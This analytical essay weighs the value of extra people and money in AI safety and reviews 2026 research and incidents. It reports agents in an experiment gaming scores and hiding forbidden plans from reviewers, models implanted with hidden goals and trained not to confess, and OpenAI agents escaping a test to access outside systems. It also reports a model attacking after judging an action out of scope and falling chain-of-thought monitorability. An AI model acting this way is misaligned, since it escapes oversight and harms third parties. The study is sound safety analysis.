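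The next table applies both models to fields of 400, 1,100 and 4,000 people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives the first two figures as the totals for 2022 and 2025, and the third is a high reading of "a few thousand". The second and third columns assume logarithmic returns, a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that doubling the field would solve 10% of the problem, which makes k about 0.14. The last two columns are scaled so that one extra person in a field of 400 has a value of 100.

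| People in the field | Share of the problem one more person solves | Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Relative value, logarithmic | Relative value, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.036% | 1 in 28,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,100 | 0.013% | 1 in 76,000 | 36 | 60 |
| 4,000 | 0.0036% | 1 in 277,000 | 10 | 32 |

When the field grew from 400 to 1,100 people, the value of an extra recruit fell by almost two thirds on the logarithmic model and by 40% on the square-root model. But even in a field of 4,000, a recruit would have a 1 in 277,000 chance of preventing the deaths of eight billion people, which is worth about 29,000 lives in expectation. Anyone who accepts the two 10% assumptions will think the work valuable at any of these sizes, so the case for it depends less on the size of the field than on those assumptions.

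Strictly, R in Cotton-Barratt's derivation is all the work done on the problem so far, not the current headcount. If the field had always grown by 21% a year, its 1,100 people in 2025 would imply about 5,800 person-years of past work, and one more person-year would add 1/5,800 to the total. The relative values in the table still hold for fields that grow at the same rate. If a field has just expanded quickly, less work has been done in it than its headcount suggests, so an extra person-year adds proportionally more.

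The larger difficulty is estimating k. Cotton-Barratt shows how to do this for medical research using past growth in resources and past health gains. If resources grow by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% increase in resources adds about 0.6 months. AI safety has no agreed measure of progress like life expectancy, so "10% per doubling" is a guess.

### When only a complete solution counts

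Cotton-Barratt's argument assumes that a field contains many problems, none of them far more important than all the rest. Alignment may not fit that assumption. If a method for aligning very capable systems is useful only once it is complete, doing 99% of the work brings almost none of the benefit.

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* shows that one can still get a similar result from uncertainty. Suppose nobody knows how much work a solution takes, but it lies somewhere between x and y, and each doubling within that range is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If people have done E units of work so far, one more unit raises the chance of success by

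1 / (E × ln(y/x)).

The 1/E is the same as before, but for a different reason. If y is 1,000 times x, doubling the effort raises the chance of success by ln(2)/ln(1,000), or about 10 percentage points, which happens to match the assumption in the table. If y is a million times x, doubling the effort adds about 5 percentage points.

The more uncertain people are about the difficulty, the less an extra unit of work is worth. The post warns against recruiting people by telling them that the world is not quite on track to solve alignment and that a focused push would make the difference. This common pitch treats a best guess about the difficulty as if it were known. The post instead recommends "moderate fatalism", the view that a person will very probably not make the difference, but that a small chance of doing so can justify the effort. The formula also fails if the difficulty lies outside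 the assumed range. If alignment needs at least a hundred times more work than anyone will do in time, the next researcher adds nothing.

### How much tractability can vary

Thomas Kwa used the logarithmic model to argue that problems differ less in tractability than people suppose. He starts with a problem where doubling the resources would solve 10% of it. If another problem were ten times as tractable, one doubling would solve all of it, and important problems that easy are rare. If it were ten times less tractable, solving 10% of it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. Kwa thinks people could do better than that on almost anything solvable in principle, including the Riemann hypothesis and a colony on Mars. Doubling the resources would therefore solve between 1% and 100% of most problems worth considering, a hundredfold range.

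Cotton-Barratt reached a similar view with a different argument. Suppose someone thinks a problem has a 50% chance of being solved by the time the field has done 100 times as much work as it has so far. Doubling the work done so far would then raise the chance of a solution by about 7.5 percentage points. If they think reaching a 50% chance would take 10,000 times as much work, the doubling would still add about 3.8 points. Making the problem a hundred times harder only halves its tractability, so Cotton-Barratt suggested that tractability may matter less than importance and neglectedness.

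Kwa allows for exceptions where returns are far from logarithmic, where a problem has no solution even in theory, or where nobody has an approach to it. The last is a real possibility for alignment. One reader pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), among the oldest organisations in the field, saw no promising approach to the core of the problem. Other researchers disagree with MIRI, but Kwa's argument cannot settle that dispute, because it applies only to problems where some approach exists.

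The hundredfold range in tractability means that, in a field of 1,100 people, a recruit's chance of preventing the catastrophe could be anywhere from 1 in 760,000 to 1 in 7,600. Uncertainty about tractability therefore matters more to the value of a recruit than whether the field has 1,100 people or 4,000.

### Objections to neglectedness as a guide

Extra work may become more valuable as a very small field grows. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have brought the world no closer to distributing a COVID vaccine to billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. Passing a law is similar, because votes short of a majority change nothing. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns might rise at very small scales, but thinks this happens more often within organisations than across whole problem areas. It also says that the first people to work on a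 problem find out whether it is solvable, which is valuable in itself. In the case of laws, campaigners seldom know exactly how many votes they lack, so each new supporter still adds some chance of success.

AI safety as a whole has over a hundred organisations and is probably large enough for people to specialise, but some of its subfields may not be. McAleese listed only 11 full-time equivalents under AI control in 2025, and a subfield that small may need more people before anyone in it can specialise. In that case, new arrivals would make joining more worthwhile for others, not less as the neglectedness term implies.

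Whether a field counts as small also depends on the problem it works on. Oesterheld (2020) argues in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* that curves of diminishing returns differ in both shape and scale, so the amount already invested does not by itself determine the value of the next dollar. A thousand people might be plenty to catalogue dangerous asteroids but far too few to build a fusion reactor, and nobody knows which of these problems alignment more closely resembles.

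A field may also be small because nothing works. 80,000 Hours cites research on the causes of ageing, which gets little money partly because many scientists think the problem is too hard. It says neglect is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons, for instance because they don't care about the people it affects. It thinks society greatly undervalues future generations, who would lose the most from an existential catastrophe.

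The recent growth of AI safety is some evidence that the field was small more because few researchers paid attention to the problem than because the problem was hopeless. Safety papers went from 0.3% to 8.3% of papers at leading conferences in seven years, and people outside the organised field wrote most of the recent ones. But researchers also follow fashion, and much of the growth was in topics such as jailbreaks, where progress is easier to publish. This growth is weaker evidence about the parts of the problem that MIRI considers hopeless.

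The value of extra work also depends on how much others will do later. Feng argues in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that a contribution is worth more if nobody else was going to make it, and treats this as a separate reason to consider neglectedness. Suppose dangerous systems arrive in five years and the field keeps growing by 21% a year. The 5,800 person-years of past work would become about 15,000, so one person-year would be 1/15,000 of the total instead of 1/5,800. Counting only past work would then overstate the value of a person-year by a factor of 2.6.

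Expected growth in the field lowers the value of joining in 2030 more than it lowers the value of joining today. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that we should prefer early work, other things being equal, because nobody knows when the risks will arrive and more people will probably work on them later. If dangerous systems come next year, only the work done by then will count, and there will be less of it than if they come later. Coefficient Giving makes the practical point that organisations need time to plan and hire.

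Finally, the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending is not part of the formula, and a high ratio can make extra safety work look more valuable than it is. 80,000 Hours separates direct effort on a problem from indirect effort by people who have other aims, such as biomedical researchers whose work also helps to explain ageing. When most of the progress comes from indirect effort, extra direct effort solves less of the problem. If AI companies make their systems safer in the ordinary course of business, some of the spending counted as capabilities is also indirect spending on safety.

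### Will companies solve the problem anyway?

According to this objection, a company has to give its AI system the right goals in order to sell it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a house-cleaning robot, which nobody would buy if it also tried to disempower its owner.

The argument works well for failures that customers notice. When OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users and their ideas however reckless they were, people noticed, and OpenAI acknowledged a major failure. The company could recognize that this was bad for the product without a charity's help. Outside researchers who work on such failures mostly find solutions that the companies would have found anyway, so the value of their work is in having those solutions a little earlier.

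Hidden failures are different, because a system with goals of its own could behave perfectly if it understands that doing so is the best way to keep those goals. Its customers would be satisfied and sales would rise. Commercial pressure might even make such a failure harder to find. OpenAI researchers found that training models not to think about unwanted actions could lead them to hide that thinking and keep misbehaving, so a company that checked only the visible reasoning would have believed it had fixed the problem.

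Sceptics conclude that the safety field is much larger than any headcount suggests. Belrose and Pope, and separately Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, give different arguments that developers will be able to control their systems with tools that improve alongside them. If they are right, dangerous behaviour will show up early as an ordinary defect, and thousands of engineers will have a reason to remove it. But 80,000 Hours concludes that the market rewards only what companies and customers can detect. It adds that the developers of current techniques are often not confident that the techniques will keep working on more capable systems, and that competition encourages companies to release products that only look safe.

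The disagreement is mostly about whether hidden failures give visible warnings first. Some have, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face over several days in 2026. An incident like that gives a developer a strong reason to act, but companies can learn from the first serious failure only if people survive it.

The companies do pay for some research on hidden failures, which weakens the claim that only charities will. Anthropic's researchers trained models to have concealed malicious goals and found that the goals could survive safety training. It is hard to tell whether commercial interest or the staff's convictions explain that work, and this matters because convictions could have less influence when competition gets worse. Either way, the objection lowers the value of extra work much more under the broad definition of AI safety than under the narrow one. A recruit who wants to do work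 that companies would not have done is more likely to find it among problems that no customer will complain about.

### What limits the field

k/R applies to an average extra worker, and the field doesn't simply need more average workers. Coefficient Giving said in September 2026 that there were more promising projects than people to work on them. Yet the programmes that train people for the field reject almost everyone who applies.

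Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some still admit fewer people than they have room for. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people will probably finish a fellowship in 2026. Both figures are rough estimates from unpublished research. McAleese counted 1,100 people in the field, so it would have to roughly double in a year to give even half of those fellows permanent jobs.

A shortage of senior people explains much of this. John Teichman of the fellowship programme MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that organisations lack experienced researchers to supervise new ones. They therefore hire only juniors who can work independently. People who can manage research are especially scarce, although they need not be outstanding researchers themselves. Operations posts are also hard to fill. An opening may attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the organisation's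 requirements, because few have both experience and knowledge of the field.

Grantmakers are even scarcer. Julian Hazell of the Astralis Foundation estimated in 2026 that between 30 and 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. It has tried to get more out of its existing staff, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved the initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation.

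The evidence on founders is weaker. A November 2025 post was titled *AI safety undervalues founders*, and Coefficient Giving has started Project Tailwind to find and fund people who want to set up ambitious organisations. But nobody seems to have published data on how many capable founders apply for support, or how many of their organisations survive. There may be enough willing founders but too few people who can help them.

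MATS reports better outcomes for its own fellows, with 80% of those who took part before 2025 going on to work on AI safety and 10% founding organisations. But MATS is unusually prestigious, and people who finished before 2025 faced less competition than the 2026 fellows will.

Coefficient Giving's statement is compatible with the rejected applicants' experience, because "people" in the statement means people Coefficient would back. A funder that is hiring also has some incentive to say it needs more candidates. Many able applicants are probably rejected by chance, because programmes that receive thousands of applications can spend only a little time on each, and even good selection methods predict job performance only moderately well.

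If an organisation filling an established post would otherwise have hired a candidate 90% as good, the successful applicant adds only a tenth of a worker. At a field size of 1,100, this reduces the table's figure of 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 760,000. This reduction doesn't apply if the post would have stayed empty, and a manager who makes five juniors employable may be worth several average workers. 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median.

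General advice to move into AI safety can therefore be wrong for most of the people who hear it, even if the field is neglected. An October 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *Advice to pivot into AI Safety is likely miscalibrated*, and the fellowship numbers are some evidence for that claim. k/R doesn't include what a person loses by giving up a good career for a 3% chance of a fellowship. The case for applying is much stronger for someone with years of management or security experience than for a new graduate, though a graduate who can apply without leaving another job loses little by trying.

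### A further dollar and a further person

Effective Altruism Concepts' *Diminishing returns* notes that a field's returns to labour and to money can differ, so it is worth asking which of them is in shorter supply. One simple way to include both is to write L for people, M for money and a for the weight on people:

progress = k × [a × ln(L) + (1 − a) × ln(M)].

An additional person is then worth ka/L, and an additional dollar is worth k(1 − a)/M. By Manifund's figures, charitable funding will be 3.3 times as large in 2026 as in 2025. If the number of people grew by 21% over the same year, the value of an additional dollar would fall by about 70% and that of an additional person by about 17%. An additional person would therefore be worth 2.7 times as many dollars as a year earlier, whatever the value of a.

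This calculation exaggerates the change in one respect, since much of the 2026 money is for work in later years. It may understate the change in another, because it assumes money can replace people more easily than it probably can. For example, a research group without a leader cannot do much with a larger budget.

More money may be on the way. Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new philanthropy but says its size and timing are unclear. One likely source is the staff of AI companies, whose shares become easier to sell and give away once a company lists on a stock exchange. In spring 2026, traders on the prediction site Manifold gave an 84% chance that Anthropic would go public by the end of March 2027. A listing would not require anyone to donate, and some donors would choose other causes.

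The expected wave of funding is a reason for donors to give early. Coefficient Giving thinks resources received now are worth more than those that arrive in two years, because organisations that expand today will be able to use the later money well. The expected funding also weakens the case for taking a well-paid job to donate to AI safety over the following decade, unless the donor supports projects that the largest funders will not. Coefficient Giving doesn't fund some kinds of project at all, and a dollar given to one of those may still do almost as much good as before.

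Money can also relieve the shortage of people. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to spend more on computing and competitive salaries. A higher salary adds to the field if it draws a researcher away from capabilities work, but not if the researcher comes from another safety group. Training senior people takes years, and funders cannot make it much faster by paying more.

The imbalance is easiest to see in grantmaking. If 30 to 60 people had to distribute the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026, each would be responsible for roughly $30 million to $60 million. Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled. If funding grows faster than these teams, extra money may go unspent until someone has time to read the proposals, while another grantmaker with good judgement could improve how tens of millions of dollars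 are spent.

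## What present techniques have achieved

AI safety has no agreed measure of progress, but experiments provide a partial one. The simplest kind of progress is a measured fall in an unwanted behaviour that also shows up on tests not used in training. Better detection also counts, such as auditors finding hidden problems they used to miss. A method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check would be worth more than either, because developers would be unable to check the work of a system that conceals its goals. By late 2026 researchers had good evidence that they could reduce specific bad behaviours, mixed evidence on detection, and very little evidence on supervising work that people cannot check.

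### Training unwanted behaviour away

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of other models, most of them small.

| Failure | What the model does | Model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer to agree with the user | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini |
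| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Covertly acquires things, or does harm, for an advantage it doesn't need | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that it otherwise treats as false | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people because of their demographic group | Olmo-3-7B |
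| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any score. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and sent it to a separate program for testing. It could repeat this process for up to 48 hours. The rules barred agents from using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers, and the testing program disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

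Chen and colleagues measured success on each benchmark by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap between its starting score and the maximum. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, which makes it hard to win by doing very well on only one. Shares of 64% and 16% have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of 32%, and a method that makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

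The training worked on all ten failures. In every case, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception. When the agents optimised for just one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

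Only a few of these failures are close to power-seeking, and the models that had them were far too weak to plan a takeover. A lower deception score on a model with two billion parameters shows that training can remove a habit, but not that it can remove a goal from a system that has reasons to protect it.

A further experiment used a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so 65% probably overstates how well its solution works. Chen and colleagues also caution that the result covers only these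 ten failures, and that they did not check whether such gains last through extensive later training on other tasks.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already described a similar approach, in which an agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours and produced 30 ideas, covering seven failures. On all seven, the AI agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

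Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct contest. The human researchers could not see how their ideas scored and revise them, whereas the agents' best result came from about 150 scored attempts. Luck alone tends to raise the best score when there are that many attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only through random error, the best score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. With four methods, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, it would be about one standard deviation above.

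The scoring rule also put the human researchers at a disadvantage because they had only one try. An agent that got a zero because its method slightly worsened one benchmark could fix the method and try again, but a researcher whose idea had the same flaw could not. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues add that these 28 people may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, since staff at the leading companies may have more time, resources and incentive to develop good ideas.

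The cost comparison is more informative than the scores. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the processors used for training. Each researcher earned $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for eight hours. Even if researchers with 150 tries would have beaten the agents, nobody could afford to give them 150 tries on every failure.

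Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. All the agents began by reading papers that people had written, so this result doesn't mean that human research was worthless here.

The agents sometimes cheated. Monitors that read the full records of 1,601 attempts flagged 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that pursued high scores more aggressively might cheat more often and be harder to catch.

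They also narrowed their claim. The first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In the later title, they dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those that people already know how to measure.

### Finding what a model hides

Training can only target a behaviour that somebody has noticed. To test whether auditors can find behaviours that a model conceals, researchers implant one in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment of this kind in which three of four teams discovered a hidden objective. In another experiment that year, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

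Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to examine, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These ranged from harmless ones, such as growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, to more worrying ones, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

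Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described the model as behaving that way. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The more effective one, KTO, used the model's own confessions as examples of what not to say. According to their shorter account of the work, it reduced the confession rate to about 1% for models trained on conversations and 2% for those trained on documents.

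The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It examined each target 16 times with each set of tools and finished each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

| What the auditing agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and text completion, with a helper model writing many varied openings | 58.0% |
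| Conversation and generated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Conversation and forced beginnings of replies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Conversation and summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Conversation and an internal adjustment meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tool raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points. It gave the target model the start of a text with no chat formatting and let the model continue it, without examining the model's internals. In response, models that had learned their behaviour from documents tended to reproduce the documents' content, and the tool succeeded on them more than 80% of the time.

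The tools did much worse on models that learned from conversations and then received the stronger training against confession, with an average success rate of 22.2%. No tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points on these models. They may be the most relevant targets, since a model that develops a hidden goal in real training won't have been trained on 40,000 documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues don't claim to know which of their models best resembles a future system.

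Even the 22.2% may overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit, because it had ten guesses and knew there was something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that such narrow training leaves traces inside a model, which may make the behaviour easier to detect than if it had arisen more gradually. They tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models. None of those 12 had the stronger training against confession, which could explain some of the gap between easy and hard targets.

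The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence from its tools. In one case, a tool for examining the model's internal features pointed to competitive programming, which was closely related to the hidden behaviour of faking solutions to impossible coding problems. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. It also never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it had that tool without a helper model. A stronger auditing agent might do better with the same tools, so 35.5% and 58.0% are not fixed limits.

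### Reading a model's internal states

Interpretability tools gave mixed results on AuditBench. Five of them raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, but slightly lowered it on the models trained more strongly not to confess. A different interpretability method produced a clearer improvement in another test.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe its own internal states in words. As a model processes text, it produces activations, which are long lists of numbers. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written explanation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, because a closer match indicates that the explanation captured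 more of what was in the activation.

The test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a single hidden motivation for dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors who had not seen the data used to implant the motivation identified it in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool. Without the tool they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The success rate rose at least fourfold, but most attempts still failed. Anthropic says it interprets the result cautiously, and it comes from only one model, whose motivation was deliberately implanted.

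The explanations can be wrong. They sometimes mention details that aren't in the text the model was reading. Anyone can check those details against the text, but false claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them with other methods. The tool also takes too much computation to run on every word of a long conversation or to monitor a model throughout its training.

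Anthropic has used the tool in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The tool also helped it find training data that had made an early version of Opus 4.6 answer some English questions in other languages. The tool has been shown to raise the detection rate and help somewhat with debugging, but Anthropic hasn't described stopping or delaying any release because of the tool's findings.

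### When the model suspects a test

The same tool produced some of the best evidence on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, such as deleting important files, the tool's explanations showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, although Claude never said so. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a common programming benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

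This matters for every result that relies on a model's behaviour in a test. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *p* when it suspects nothing and at rate *q* when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in a share *a* of test runs. The test then measures

m = (1 − a) × p + a × q.

If the model always behaves well when suspicious, *q* is zero and the true rate is m ÷ (1 − a). The true rate is then 1.2 times the measured one when *a*, the share of suspicious runs, is 16%, and 1.35 times when it is 26%. These corrections are small, but comparing two measured rates can be misleading if *a* changes between them. If training cut the measured rate from 10% to 2% but also raised *a* from 20% to 84%, the rate of misbehaviour among unsuspecting models would be 12.5% both before and after, so the training would have taught the model only to recognise tests.

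Suspicion can also bias results in the other direction. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it would otherwise avoid, in which case *q* is greater than *p* and the test exaggerates the danger. Without an independent measure of what the model suspects, nobody can tell which error is larger. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues sensibly rejected any training method that increased evaluation awareness. But the measures of awareness are imperfect, which limits how much we can trust any fall in bad behaviour.

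### Where people cannot check the work

In all of these experiments, the experimenters knew the right answer or had a benchmark they trusted. Scalable oversight is for situations where people have neither. Researchers often study it indirectly, by having a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one, much as people might one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described a study in which AI agents researched this problem. Researchers usually measure success by how much of the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model's full ability the training recovers. Jengar (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five. The agents worked 800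 hours in total and cost $18,000.

That is a striking result on a problem much closer to the hard part of alignment. But the experimenters could calculate the 97% only because they had the correct answers and withheld them from the strong model. The agents would have no score to improve if nobody could verify the system's answers.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could fail for this reason even if the AIs doing it are honest and an alignment solution exists. Much alignment research involves judgements with no clear standard, such as whether a set of experiments gives enough reason to trust a model. People are bad at supervising such judgements, and the AIs may make systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. Developers would then be confident that they had aligned the next model when they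 hadn't.

Chen and colleagues accept much of this argument, which is partly why they chose failures with existing benchmarks. They also expect progress to slow when failures appear only after an agent has worked for days, since each attempt would then take days instead of half an hour. Capabilities research might not slow as much, because feedback is easier to get there. In another study, Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents, which automated research uses, found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

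### The failures of 2026

In July 2026, while these experiments were under way, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform used by AI developers. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, they were trying to complete their assignment. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that more than 1,000 agents took part. Neither article suggests that the agents had long-term goals of their own. But they took access nobody had given them because it was useful for a task, which is the kind of intermediate step that the power-seeking argument predicts.

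OpenAI later reviewed its models' past activity and informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The problems also extended beyond accidents in tests of hacking ability. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in experimental scenarios.

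Anthropic had cybersecurity incidents too, and found that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted limits, so the model has to either give up or break the rules. It also found that what it calls biased reasoning had become less common from one released model to the next, and hypothesises that better training environments are responsible. It found no single root cause for the incidents.

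In September 2026, OpenAI's testing led it to abandon its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had become better at finishing complex tasks, and OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is done. Jain said it was difficult to make an agent persist through obstacles without also making it overstep its limits.

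This is evidence both for and against tractability. The tests found a problem before release, and OpenAI acted on it at some commercial cost. But ordinary tests can reveal this sort of behaviour, and it had got worse since the previous model. OpenAI plans to look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Broadly the same approach worked on the ten benchmark failures, so the next GPT-6 model will be a test of whether it works on a current product.

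The model that OpenAI did release, GPT-6 Astra, has a mixed record. OpenAI found it less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated tests, Astra carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway. The institute tested the model without OpenAI's usual safeguards and said that awareness of the simulation may have affected its behaviour. Both findings can be true, because a model can break fewer rules overall but break a particular kind more often, a difference that a single overall score would hide.

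### Losing sight of the reasoning

Many leading models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can use another model to check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This has been one of the more useful safeguards because it can reveal a model's intention before the model acts, but it works only if the written reasoning reflects the reasoning that produces the action.

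This safeguard became weaker with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's documentation for the model reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from its chain of thought, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra also scored 60.9% on a measure of how well it can control what its reasoning looks like, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. Forkast calls the change an improvement, and it may be one for users who want reasoning in a certain style, but a model that can shape its visible reasoning on request could also use that ability to mislead monitors.

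OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to avoid the monitors, so the tests show what the model could do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is reassuring about the present model, but a safety argument is weaker if it depends on a model not using an ability than if it depends on the model lacking that ability.

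Part of the concern is about Astra's design, which lets the model do more of its computation internally by passing information through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, which could produce models whose reasoning nobody can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

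Safety researchers hadn't lost any skill between the two models. A decision on the capabilities side can therefore reverse progress in safety. Adding safety staff won't prevent this unless they can influence how companies design models.

After the incidents, OpenAI said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it admitted that such documents would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described alignment, isolated test environments, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring as layers of protection. If one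 layer fails, another may hold, though the Hugging Face incident began with a failure of isolation and continued for days.

### Where more effort helped

Computing power gave the clearest return. In the work on the ten failures, the best score rose as the agents made more attempts, and each attempt was cheap. Returns to this kind of search probably diminish. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and each attempt is independent, going from 75 attempts to 150 improves the best idea by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and going from 150 to 300 adds roughly the same again, which is close to logarithmic. The real returns may be better because the agents build on one another's work.

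Neither larger training sets nor a wider range of ideas improved results. Sharing findings seemed to matter. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading each other's findings on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the initial literature review lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each of these comparisons rests on a single run, so they are only suggestive.

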